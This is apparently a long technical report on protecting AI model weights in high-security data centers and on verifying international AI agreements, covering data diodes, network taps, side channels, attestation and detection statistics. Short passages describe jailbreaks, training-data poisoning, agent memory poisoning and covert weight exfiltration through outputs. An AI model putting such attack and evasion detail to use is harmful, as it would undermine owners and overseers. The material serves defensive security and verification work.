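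By 2026 the security level numbers were in common use, and RAND itself had extended them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the scale to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. It renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and adds ISL1 to ISL5, for insights. Limits on network speed can't stop an engineer from carrying an insight out in their head, so the new levels rely mainly on dividing knowledge among staff. A company could reasonably choose WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights, so writers now need to specify whether "level 4" refers to weights or insights.

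The attacker categories may also shift. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a US national effort to reach SL5 and expects AI models to strengthen attackers with fewer resources. If so, a criminal group with a capable model might carry out attacks that only states could manage in 2024, and SL3 measures would no longer be enough against it.

### RAND's secure inference data center

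RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 4, 2026) presents a design for SL5 buildings that only perform *inference*, the running of a finished model to answer requests. This narrows the problem considerably, because a finished model can run on software that hardly changes, whereas researchers developing a model need to change its code constantly.

The design divides the facility's computers into strictly separate partitions, called realms, so that an intruder who takes over one realm does not control the rest. The realms are connected by *data diodes*, hardware links that carry data in only one direction. A common type has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and only a light detector at the other, so no software command can make it send data back.

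RAND relies on *formally verified* protocols for messages that cross between realms. Engineers specify exactly which messages may cross and in what form, then prove mathematically that the design obeys these rules for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Such proofs are practical only for small systems, which is one reason RAND wants parts with as few functions as possible. An ordinary server has remote management, spare ports and support for many kinds of software, any of which an attacker might exploit. RAND's method covers the design from concept to circuit, and applies formal methods to the components that need the highest assurance.

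RAND accepts that a building like this will not suit most customers. Its outside connections are limited, its software is fixed, and very few people may enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) shows how designers can arrive at such choices. These slides from March may describe a separate project, but Comer works at RAND and the task was also to protect an AI data center from a state. Comer and Young began with the facility's goals and the losses it must avoid, sketched the steps of its work, and removed every step and feature they could do without. The resulting design has a service that can be slow and intermittent, fixed software with no networking, custom equipment, restricted physical inputs and minimal staff on site. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data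 center has limited potential.

RAND's claim that companies can build such facilities today with proven technologies seems to contradict its 2024 report, which stated that SL5 was not yet possible. The change probably reflects different assumptions about the service more than technical progress. In 2024 RAND assumed that customers would have online access to the model at nearly all times, and judged that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a capable state. The new design gives up both easy online access and off-the-shelf products.

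### The path of one request

Suppose the government ministry in the running example uses such a facility during a flood, and wants the model to turn 40 field reports into a list of roads to close. One plausible arrangement of RAND's building blocks would handle the request as follows:

1. An official sends the reports over a dedicated line to an intake partition, which holds no weights.
2. The intake partition reduces the message to a permitted form, for instance plain text of limited length with a request number, and rejects everything else.
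3. A data diode carries the text to the partition that holds the model. The intake partition gets no confirmation of receipt, so it sends the text several times or adds data for correcting errors.
4. The model processes the text on fixed software. It cannot search the web for road conditions, and no administrator can log in from outside.
5. An exit partition checks the length, format and timing of the answer.
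6. Another diode, which points outward, carries the answer to the ministry's line, and the official matches it to the request by its number.

An intruder who controls the intake partition can send hostile prompts but cannot read the weights. One who controls the exit partition can read answers but cannot send commands to the model. However, a partition that inspects the reports must be able to read them, so the ministry has to trust it with their contents.

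The weights could still leak through the outward diode. If a malformed request exploited a flaw in the model's software, the compromised software could hide pieces of the weights in its answers. A hardware limit on the outgoing data rate reduces this danger. At ten kilobytes per second, a one-terabyte model would take more than three years to leak, while the same line could carry two or three four-kilobyte answers every second, which is plenty for one ministry. A commercial service that produced a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, would need a line 400 times as fast, and the same model could leak through it in three days.

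This may partly explain why experts whom RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both groups could be right about different services. But a limit based on the size of the weights does not prevent distillation, in which the attacker wants only the model's answers.

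### Cross-domain solutions and AI workloads

The intake and exit partitions resemble what defense and intelligence agencies call *cross-domain solutions*, systems that pass controlled information between networks of different trust levels. A conventional one might let weather data into a classified network only if each message has a fixed format and each number lies within a permitted range. It blocks other messages or sends doubtful ones to a person. NIST SP 800-53 notes that the more advanced filters are generally not available in commercial off-the-shelf products.

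AI workloads fit this approach badly because their inputs are so varied. A prompt may contain free text, images, audio or code. No fixed format can exclude a *jailbreak*, a prompt that makes a model ignore its rules, because it can be written in ordinary English. The answers are just as varied, so a compromised model could encode secrets in its choice of words. The volumes are also much larger than those of weather reports, and a human reviewer cannot read terabytes of training data.

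*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) handles incoming data with a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. All outside data waits there while automated detectors look for poisoned training data, jailbreaks and other hostile content. People then review what the detectors quarantine, or a sample if there is too much. The detectors are the main weakness, because anything they wrongly clear may enter the internal systems without human review. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and that sufficient detection depends on research breakthroughs that may not come.

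### The UK research programme

Adapting cross-domain solutions to AI is the first of eight research areas in the UK government's January 2026 call for information. The call comes from a joint programme of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. The programme asked companies and researchers for up to five pages on threats, possible protections and their costs, and the evidence that would give confidence in a solution.

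One reply came from the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group under the Linux Foundation that promotes confidential computing. It argues that model owners should assume the infrastructure is untrusted, keep their decryption keys in a separate hardware module and release them only after attestation. The table lists the consortium's proposals alongside the eight areas.

| Research area | What the UK government is looking for | Consortium's answer |
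|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross-domain solutions | Controlled flows between AI systems of different trust levels, at usable speed | None |
| 2. Trusted computing | Evidence that machines run approved hardware, software, weights and agents | Remote attestation before any sensitive data moves |
| 3. Digital rights management for models | Ways to prevent copying and confirm which weights are running | Keys that only an approved, attested software image can obtain |
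| 4. Verifiable confidential compute | Better resistance to side channels and stronger assurance | Attestation reports that work across different chip makers |
| 5. Advanced cryptography | Less exposure of data and models | Encryption that future quantum computers could not break |
| 6. Monitoring of interconnects | Detection of intruders and theft on the links between accelerators, servers and storage | None |
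| 7. Observability | Records of the whole AI system for finding anomalies and investigating incidents | None |
| 8. Adversarial machine learning defense | Protection against queries that reveal the model or its data | Hardware isolation, along with monitoring and rate limits |

Three areas have no answer because confidential computing protects data inside a machine, while those areas concern traffic between machines and the records of what those machines did. In area 4, the consortium writes about compatible reports, although the government also asked about side channels.

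The consortium concedes that nobody can fully prevent attackers from extracting a model through its normal interface, and that hardware isolation does not stop someone from planting malicious instructions in an AI agent's long-term memory. It also warns that secrets may leak through logs and that the paths to accelerators may not be fully protected. Its proposal would still improve matters for the model owner in the example, who currently relies on contracts and certificates. But the owner would then rely on the chip makers' word instead of the operator's, and some chip makers have an interest in selling the proposed protections.

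HackerOne's *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026) is also dated February 27. The UK government planned to use the responses to shape near-term pilots, including structured evaluation in a controlled environment, and said it might publish a short summary of themes. No summary or pilot appears to have followed. For now, the programme is evidence of which problems the government considers unsolved.

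### Level 5 as a written standard

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the most developed attempt to turn SL5 into requirements a company could follow. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, participants include AI companies, data center operators, chip providers and security researchers. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief appear in the draft's acknowledgments, though this does not mean they endorse it. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

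Version 0.1, from March 2026, is a partial overlay on SP 800-53. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and new chips. It describes attackers as operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars and a state's infrastructure.

The network in the draft is *air-gapped*, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. It contains Weight Enclaves, which are smaller isolated areas for the machines that need the weights. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and each enclave must fit within a single building. Data too large to send at the limited speed travels on encrypted disks. Traffic between buildings in the wider network passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the data.

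The shielding rules require protection against leaking radio signals and power-line analysis, which helps fill a gap that the Foundation for American Innovation found in common standards. They draw on the US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Although a government official normally accredits such rooms, the draft gives this role to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. A model owner that runs its own building may find this acceptable, but an outsider who distrusts the operator would have to rely on the operator's own accreditation.

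The draft also serves a different purpose from RAND's inference facility. It is meant mainly for an AI company close to automating its own research, so it covers development, training and internal use, and users can connect only from a hardened room. The hospital and the bank in the example could not send requests to such a network from their own offices.

Other texts are at an earlier stage. NIST's July workshop program (2026) lists talks on the SL5 overlay, a "RAND SL3 Standard", and AI705, an overlay for secure work areas and protection against emissions at AI data centers. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), NIST's own draft on AI data centers, SP 800-239, responds to the US AI Action Plan's call for high-security standards. The draft does not set requirements for SL5. No independent body yet certifies companies to SL5 on the basis of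 any of these texts.

### Remaining trust, costs and the limits of a design study

All of these designs still depend on the chip manufacturer. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, accelerators accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, which blocks changes by the operator but not by the manufacturer. They recognize that someone who alters a chip during production can bypass every other protection. Their remedies include screening the developers, inspecting parts and testing a sample of accelerators before accepting them, but a carefully hidden back door could get past all three.

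Using encryption devices from two suppliers helps protect data because the second device sees only data the first has already encrypted. Using two suppliers does not protect model weights on accelerators, which have to decrypt the weights to compute with them. A model owner who ran the same model on chips from two makers could compare the results and might catch a chip that tampers with answers, but would also expose the weights to two makers instead of one.

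Shared suppliers also weaken the argument for using many layers of defense. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of defeating each of SL5's eight layers, and the layers are independent, the chance of defeating all eight is 1 in 256, or about 0.4 percent. But if every layer runs on one company's chips, and there is a 5 percent chance that the attacker has a back door in those chips that defeats every layer, the chance of defeating all eight is at least 5 percent.

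The two SL5 designs differ on whether current hardware is adequate. RAND considers its inference facility buildable now, whereas Thiergart and colleagues find that current accelerators fall short of SL5. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, and commercial threat models leave out physical attacks. The designs may differ because RAND relies more on the isolation of the building. That approach is sound when the model owner controls the building, but if a foreign operator controls it, the operator's technicians are already inside and the model owner needs accelerators that protect themselves. According to the draft, these are likely to take years to develop.

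Once in use, these designs mostly make people's work harder. A user of RAND's facility gives up convenient access and quick updates. Under the SL5 draft, programmers may not write code interactively inside a Weight Enclave, and at least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present in the hardened rooms. Training one model across several sites may become impossible. As a speculative alternative, the draft suggests carrying disks between sites once a day to combine the results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting a company's insights at the top two levels will conflict even more with productivity, because the measures could restrict researchers' travel and conversation. A company under competitive pressure may therefore postpone SL5 even if it knows how to build it.

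No design study can show whether a finished building would keep out a state. A formal proof shows that a design follows its written rules, but not that the rules cover every attack, that the factory built the chip as drawn, or that a technician connected the diode the right way round. RAND's 2024 report names the Iranian nuclear program among the organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. It also assumes that capable states have methods unknown to outside experts, and designers cannot check their plans against methods they don't know about.

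RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. Testers hired to attack a prototype would have far fewer resources than the 1,000 experts and billion dollars in the SL5 threat model, so their tests could reveal flaws in the design but couldn't show that it would keep out a state.

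## Designs for verification when neither side trusts the other's hardware

The SL5 designs work best for a model owner that controls its own building. Two rival states that sign an AI agreement have a harder problem, because each wants to check data centers that the other controls and suspects the other's chips contain hidden functions. Suppose the host government in the running example is helping the operator conceal last March's training run. The rival government would then want to install its own devices, but these might copy the model owner's weights or the hospital's records. Buying the devices from a neutral country would help only if each government believed the other had not tampered with them.

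### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues from July 2025, divides the inspectors' task into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that the machines did the work that was declared, that this work complied with the rules, that known data centers did no other large jobs, and that nobody has a secret data center or a large scattered collection of chips. A cheat who knew the chance of being caught by each check would target the weakest, so if inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching a violation in three of the checks and a 20 percent chance in the other, their overall chance of catching that cheat would be roughly 20 percent.

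Baker and colleagues then describe six layers, three technical and three that depend on people. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could in principle complete all four checks.

| Layer | What it can detect | Weakness elsewhere that it covers | Its own main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Code and data that differ from the declared work | Imprecision of measurements from outside the chip | Depends on the chip's designer and manufacturer |
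| Network taps | Traffic that the declared work does not explain | Chips whose security features nobody trusts | Cannot interpret encrypted traffic without the key |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | More power or time than the declared work needs | Traffic that taps miss or cannot interpret | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Any violation that an employee knows of and reports | Secret sites, and tampering with technical devices | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
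| Interviews of staff | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Employees who would never volunteer a report | Accomplices who lie well |
| National intelligence | Violations in a state that refuses to cooperate | Dependence of the other layers on cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The chip layer gives the most detailed evidence, since each chip would sign a certificate of how it produced its results. It is also the hardest layer to repair if its security features turn out to be flawed. Replacing four million accelerators, about the number Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Taps and sensors can be added to existing machines, and their makers can design them for security alone, whereas a chip maker also has to compete on speed. But the most complete taps would have to sit between individual accelerators, which would require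 changes to proprietary networking parts.

The layers that depend on people, such as whistleblowing and interviews, are the easiest to set up, and they also protect the technical layers. An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because the change needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. A large AI project also employs many potential witnesses. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors. But AI systems may take over some of this work and leave fewer people who could report a violation. A state could also limit knowledge of a violation to a small, carefully vetted group, in which case whistleblowing and interviews would probably both fail.

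All of this applies to violations that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Smaller violations could fall within the margins of error. Many of the technical methods do not exist yet or have not been tested against a serious attacker.

### How the low-trust design works

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, works out the network taps in much more detail. It is a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, and it asks specialists to point out its mistakes. The prover is a government that colludes with all its domestic companies. The verifier is a similar alliance, which also wants to steal the prover's weights, code and data. In the running example, the host government and the operator would be the prover, and the rival government would be the verifier. A request from the hospital would go through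 the system as follows:

1. The request enters a group of a few hundred accelerators over a cable with a network tap. The accelerators exchange data freely within the group, but everything that enters or leaves passes the tap.
2. The tap computes hashes of bundles of network packets. It has no information about where the hospital's request begins or ends. It also adds no time stamps, because a dishonest device could hide information in their last digits.
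3. The hashes leave over an optical fiber that splits in two, so that the operator and the rival government receive identical copies. The rival government receives nothing else at this stage.
4. The operator stores the traffic and computes the same hashes from it, which confirms that the tap sent nothing else. It also writes a manifest, a list of what it claims each stretch of traffic contained.
5. At some later date, the rival government picks hashes at random and sends its selection over a one-way link to an air-gapped room in the operator's data center.
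6. The operator has to supply the traffic behind those hashes, together with the model weights, software versions and other details that are necessary to repeat the work.
7. The room contains three small clusters. The operator trusts one, the rival government another, and a third party the last. Each checks the traffic against the hashes and then runs the computation again.
8. Each cluster tests the work against the agreement, for example whether the model was on a list of approved models.
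9. The clusters compare their results. An answer leaves the room only if all three agree, and both governments receive it. If everything is in order, the answer may just repeat the hashes that the rival government selected.

The operator fails the challenge if it can't produce the traffic or if the traffic doesn't match the hashes. The two governments have to investigate if a computation gives a different result when rerun, or if the three clusters disagree. When the clusters disagree, there is also no output.

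Because recording is separate from checking, the verifier can examine a record years later with better software, so a cheat would have to pass tests that nobody has written yet. However, the hospital's prompts enter the room in readable form whenever the random selection includes them. The design keeps them from leaving the room, but the hospital has no machine of its own there and would have to trust the parties that do.

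The design suits inference better than training. Answers to customers travel over ordinary network connections, which are slow enough to tap cheaply. In training, accelerators exchange far more data over much faster internal links. Cankaya would either draw the monitored boundary around the whole training cluster or tap a random sample of the internal traffic, though the second option still needs engineering tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a cruder check that might answer the rival government's question about March. The operator would divide its accelerators into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside. The slow links could carry text but not the much larger updates that accelerators exchange in training, so combining many groups into one training run would be inefficient.

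### Several simple devices instead of one trusted chip

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up on the simpler design, in which both governments rely on one tamper-proof chip in each server, because nobody knows how to prove that a complicated chip has no back door. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a circuit by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. This adds no components and leaves the layout unchanged, and it would be very hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

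Cankaya proposes instead that each government trust only its own computers, and that both inspect a few parts that cannot compute. These include fiber splitters, which in their simplest form are strands of glass fused together, so an inspector can check one with a microscope. A splitter lets the operator receive exactly what the rival government receives and compare it with its own calculation, so the operator would notice if the rival government's tap added even one secret bit to the hashes.

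A dishonest tap could still hide information in small variations of the light or in the timing of the hashes. The operator therefore passes the signal through its own converter, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back into fresh light at times the operator chooses. This removes the hidden variations, but the converter could also alter the hashes. Another splitter therefore sends the converter's output back to the rival government's tap, which compares it with what the tap originally sent.

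Rerunning a large model needs fast accelerators, which are too complicated for either side to verify. Each party in the room therefore has a small, simple computer that gives instructions to a fast but untrusted one. The small computer passes on the inputs of the declared work but withholds the declared result, so a sabotaged accelerator can't return that result without computing it. As a precedent for small checking devices, Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a research prototype that checks an untrusted processor's output with a device whose design takes only 3,543 lines of code.

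As with the layers of SL5, a flaw that all three clusters share would defeat the design, so Cankaya wants parts from separate supply chains and as little common code as possible. Requiring all three to agree prevents a single dishonest party from forging a clean result, but also allows that party to block one.

### Guards, sensors and hidden channels

The tap is useless if the operator can reach its accelerators without going through it, so the design depends on physical security. Guards, cameras or sensors would continuously monitor the outer perimeter, the taps' cabling, and who enters the building and what they touch. Inspectors would examine a random sample of the optical parts and seals, sometimes taking a part to a laboratory. The inspections would not make either government rely on the other's chips. Cankaya suggests using guards of diverse backgrounds who watch one another, which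 partly replaces trust in chips with trust in people. The draft does not describe how the two sides would install the devices safely, and it lists their power supply as an open question.

An operator might also try to get data past the tap through side channels, for instance by making the servers emit faint radio signals or varying their power draw. Cankaya considers radio and power lines the most serious routes. The verifier can weaken the signals with enclosures and filters, or mask them with noise. One technique, look-through jamming, transmits noise with short pauses so that a receiver can check for forbidden signals. Equipment for protecting classified rooms already does much of this, but workers assemble the best power filters largely by hand, which is too slow for thousands of server racks.

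The aim is to keep hidden channels below about a thousand bits per second, since eliminating them is much harder. At that speed, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 years, and the channel would be too slow for large-scale training. It could still carry about 30 tokens per second, enough to supply text to a few secret users. The limit therefore protects much better against large violations than against small ones, such as an intelligence service getting an approved model to answer a few forbidden questions. Cankaya names forbidden use of an approved model as the hardest violation to detect.

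### Deterring a cheat who wants to stay hidden

No data center could keep out every attack by a capable state, and Cankaya argues that verification does not require this. The argument comes from *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, a work on cryptography by Aumann and Lindell. A *covert adversary* is willing to cheat but wants to avoid being caught. A thief of model weights needs to succeed only once and may not care if the victim finds out afterwards. A state that wants to keep the benefits of an agreement while breaking it has to stay hidden every time. Cheating is a bad bet for such a state when

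*chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.*

Suppose a state expects to gain 10 units from a secret project and, if caught, to lose 50 from sanctions and the collapse of the agreement. Cheating would stop being worthwhile once the chance of detection reached 20 percent. If the state could halve the loss to 25 by blaming the evidence on a malfunction, that threshold would rise to 40 percent. If it expected the project to bring a decisive military advantage worth more than any punishment, even certain detection would not deter it.

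The argument also does not apply to a state that decides to break the agreement openly. It is weaker, too, because a state can practice its attacks in secret on a replica of the monitoring system and might then attempt only those with a very low chance of detection. Cankaya acknowledges this problem but replies that an attack would have to get past every layer at once, on every attempt.

### How many records to check

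Random sampling gives the chance of detection a number. Let *f* be the share of records that are false and *n* the number of records that the verifier checks. Each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on an honest record. The chance that all *n* checks do so is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n.*

If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 1 − *f* is 0.999, and the chance that 300 checks miss every false record is 0.999^300, or about 74 percent. The verifier therefore has about a 26 percent chance of finding at least one. With 3,000 checks, that chance rises to about 95 percent. Larger violations are easier to find, so if 1 percent of the records are false, 300 checks are enough for a 95 percent chance of detection. In the example above, where a 20 percent chance of detection was enough to deter the state, 300 checks would be enough even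 for the smaller violation. If the state could halve its loss from being caught, the verifier would need about 510 checks.

As long as there are many more records than checks, showing that violations are below a given percentage takes about the same number of checks in a large data center as in a small one. But the same percentage allows more violations in the larger data center. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 accelerators that answers 17 billion requests a day. If about 11,000 checks a day found no violations, they would show with 95 percent confidence that less than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules. More than four million forbidden requests could still go undetected every day.

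The checks in that example are *zero-knowledge proofs*, cryptographic proofs that show a computation is correct without revealing its private data. They could eventually replace the air-gapped room. One published system took 803 seconds on a single accelerator to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, so 100 accelerators could produce the 11,000 daily proofs. Cankaya estimates that producing as many proofs for a model 100 times as large would take 1,000 accelerators, assuming a trend seen in much smaller models continues. The proofs use whole numbers, so they cannot yet exactly reproduce a real accelerator's rounding errors.

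The formula depends on three assumptions, and a capable cheat would attack all of them.

The verifier must choose records at random, so that the operator can't predict or influence which ones it checks. The commitments help because they bind the operator to its records before it learns which were chosen. But if the verifier relies too much on the operator's manifest, the operator could still influence the selection. For example, if the verifier checked only records labeled as prompts, the operator could hide forbidden work by labeling it "file download".

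Checking the records can expose a secret job only if the records are complete. If the job ran on a machine without a tap, none of the records are false (*f* = 0), and even a million checks would find nothing.

Audits also need a test that reliably distinguishes false records from honest ones. Suppose 0.1 percent of records are false, and recomputation identifies only half of the false records it is used to check. The chance that a random check finds a false record then falls from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, and 3,000 checks detect the violation about 78 percent of the time instead of 95. The test may also wrongly reject honest records. If it rejects one in 10,000, about 26 percent of audits with 3,000 checks will produce a false alarm against an honest operator. With daily audits, this would happen about twice a week.

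### Building the checks into new hardware

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), commissioned by the British government research agency ARIA, takes the approach that Cankaya advises against. In its design, called *flexHEG*, each accelerator would have a *guarantee processor* that checks what the accelerator does against agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor sits directly in the path of the accelerator's data, for instance as a replacement for its network card, so it could count the operations in a training run without relying on the accelerator's own reports. Guarantee processors on different accelerators would communicate over encrypted links, so they could enforce a limit on a run that uses many accelerators. They would accept new rules only with the approval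 of enough parties from a list fixed in advance.

Compared with Cankaya's design, flexHEG needs no room for rerunning the work and may give an answer immediately. It can also deal with a state that cheats openly, a breach that Cankaya's taps would record but could not stop. A *tamper-evident* enclosure, which shows traces of interference, is enough to support claims about the past. For promises about the future, Petrie and Aarne want a *tamper-responsive* enclosure, which permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can get around the rules. If a state renounced the agreement and broke open its servers, it would be left with disabled chips.

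The drawback is that both governments have to trust the same small processor. Petrie and Aarne would publish its design and let outsiders verify finished systems, but a published design does not prove that the factory followed it. That problem led Cankaya to use several devices. A government might also be reluctant to buy machines that a mistake or a hostile update could switch off.

Building the processor into new accelerators would also be slow. It would take an estimated one to four years, and older accelerators would remain useful for advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so accelerators without the processor would remain important for 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. Petrie and Aarne want large-scale deployment by 2027, well before that period would end. Adding the processor to existing servers, either in a spare slot or in place of the network card or baseboard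 management controller, would be quicker, but an attacker could detach it more easily.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares 20 proposed mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close they are to use. It classes claims based on flexHEG as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Of the six verification mechanisms, only physical inspection is fully ready. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least mature, and that they could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

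This leads Ansari to argue for a lower standard of protection. A state with a specialized laboratory can open a chip and alter its circuits with a focused beam of ions, but it has to work chip by chip, which would be economically implausible for thousands of chips. Ansari therefore thinks chips don't have to be impossible for a state to break into, as long as an attack leaves traces that an inspector can find later. This approach is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA combines accounts of declared material with inspections, surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. It can't prevent a government from removing material, but it can make the removal hard to hide.

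The comparison supports the covert-adversary argument, since a trace deters only a state that fears discovery. It is less convincing for sabotage during manufacture. Ansari calls this the more serious threat from states, because one back door added in a design or at a factory can spread to an entire production run. The saboteur doesn't have to open the finished chip, so its seal stays intact. Cankaya's separate devices protect better against this threat, as long as the saboteur has not reached all the suppliers.

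Computing is also harder to verify than uranium in some ways. Inspectors can reweigh a stock of uranium, but they can't check a past computation unless somebody recorded it. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so no inventory shows a loss. However, nuclear arms control has already produced systems that resemble Cankaya's air-gapped room. Two of them, CIVET and TRIS, take secret radiation measurements and show inspectors only whether the object passed. These systems perform one narrow task, while the room would have to rerun large language models and judge what people used them for.

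The IAEA's history also suggests how the six layers might work in practice. Baker and colleagues write that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services, and that the parties to an AI agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

### Objections and replies

**Undeclared computers.** Taps and guarantee processors can monitor only the machines they are installed on, so the simplest way to cheat is to build a second data center and not declare it. The usual proposal for preventing this is to track chips from the factory onward. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors this over searching for secret data centers, because only a few companies make advanced chips, while distributed training can combine many modest sites. Ansari cites the INTELLECT-1 training run, whose computers synchronized only once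 every 38 minutes, as an example of how little communication may be necessary.

The reply is reasonable for future chips but weaker for the millions already sold, because inspectors would have to trace their owners. If a state makes its own chips, inspectors would also need access to its factories. The main backup is the layers that depend on people. For example, a state that hid a data center underwater might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and someone there might reveal it. Even so, no scheme will find every chip. As algorithms improve, a given number of hidden chips can do more, so Baker and colleagues expect verification to provide time to build defenses rather than prevent dangerous uses forever.

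Silent data corruption or a software error can cause a mismatch between two runs even when nobody has cheated. If a government can plausibly blame a malfunction, it has less to fear from detection. But if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya wants both sides to measure the normal error rate before the system goes into service and to agree on a procedure that ends in a clear finding, but leaves others to design that procedure. Baker and colleagues offer a rough outline, in which the verifier could ask for an explanation, investigate a particular site, demand more intrusive checks, request a temporary shutdown of some clusters, and finally impose partial penalties.

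Statistics can help auditors detect cheating even when nobody can explain an individual mismatch. If one honest record in 10,000 fails, 3,000 checks should produce 0.3 failures on average. Three or more would occur by chance in only about 0.4 percent of audits, so three failures would justify an investigation. However, if a cheat falsified only one record in 10,000, the resulting failures would be hard to distinguish from ordinary errors.

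**Leaks through the verifier's own devices.** The air-gapped room contains a computer that the rival government built and that handles weights and customers' data in readable form. Even a few leaked bits could matter, so the room needs stricter protection than the data center around it. This seems manageable because the room may hold as few as three server racks.

One leak gets past shielding. The rival government's cluster can deliberately give a wrong answer, which blocks the result, and the interruption itself is a signal. Cankaya counts each interruption as one bit and proposes a limit on the number of faults before an investigation starts. The limit should probably be stricter than that count suggests, because which check fails also carries information. A cluster could reveal ten bits by choosing which one of 1,024 checks to disrupt. A few dozen such faults over several years could give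 away an encryption key.

Cankaya wants a system that can be deployed within weeks or months of an agreement, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 percent. Companies already sell network taps, fiber splitters and one-way links, which makes this more realistic than waiting for new accelerators. But nobody has built the whole system, and some parts are missing, such as a filter hardwired into a simple chip that removes hidden messages from network traffic, and a tested way for the two sides' devices to raise an alarm when they disagree.

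If an agreement came sooner, the verifier would have to rely more on people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often replace immature technology, for instance by having inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras. Governments that signed an agreement now could start with those visits, interviews and protection for whistleblowers. These measures would probably reveal that a hall of accelerators was missing, but they would reveal much less about what the remaining accelerators had computed in the past.

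## Laboratory tests of attestation and confidential computing

Cankaya's system would work without trusted chips, but nobody has built it. Until someone does, a model owner that wants to run its model in a foreign data center has to rely on the combination of attestation and confidential computing that chip makers already sell. Since 2025, researchers have measured how much these products slow a model down and have found several ways to defeat them.

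### From power-on to the decryption key

Attestation begins in the factory, where the maker builds a unique key pair into each chip and issues a certificate for it, as the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, describes in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026). The chip signs its reports with the private key, and the certificate lets anyone confirm that the signature came from one of that maker's chips. Attestation is more fragile than secure boot because anyone who extracts the private key can forge reports. Secure boot needs no secret on the device, only a public key that nobody can overwrite, according to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025).

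When the machine starts, each program measures the next one before handing over control. Measuring a program means computing its hash, which the chip then combines with the value already in a protected register:

*new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)*

A change to any program, or to the order in which they start, gives a different final value.

Nvidia has published a reference architecture that applies this to servers with an Intel or AMD processor and Nvidia accelerators. Suppose the US model owner in the running example wants to start its model on one of the foreign operator's servers. It first encrypts the weights and gives the decryption key to a *key broker*, a program that it runs on its own premises. It also records *reference values*, the measurements that an approved machine should produce. The rest happens when the server starts:

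1. The operator launches a virtual machine. The processor encrypts that machine's memory with a key that the operator's software cannot read, and measures the virtual machine's software as it loads.
2. A small program inside the virtual machine requests the decryption key. The broker replies with a *nonce*, a random number that it will never use again.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurements and the nonce. A copy of last week's report would contain the wrong nonce, so the operator cannot reuse it.
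4. The accelerator signs a report of its own, which shows that it is a genuine Nvidia product with its protection switched on.
5. A verifier checks both signatures against the makers' certificates and compares the measurements with the reference values.
6. If the results satisfy the model owner's policy, the broker sends the key in a form that only this virtual machine can read. Nvidia sets the broker to deny any request without valid evidence by default.
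7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and passes them to the accelerator over an encrypted link.

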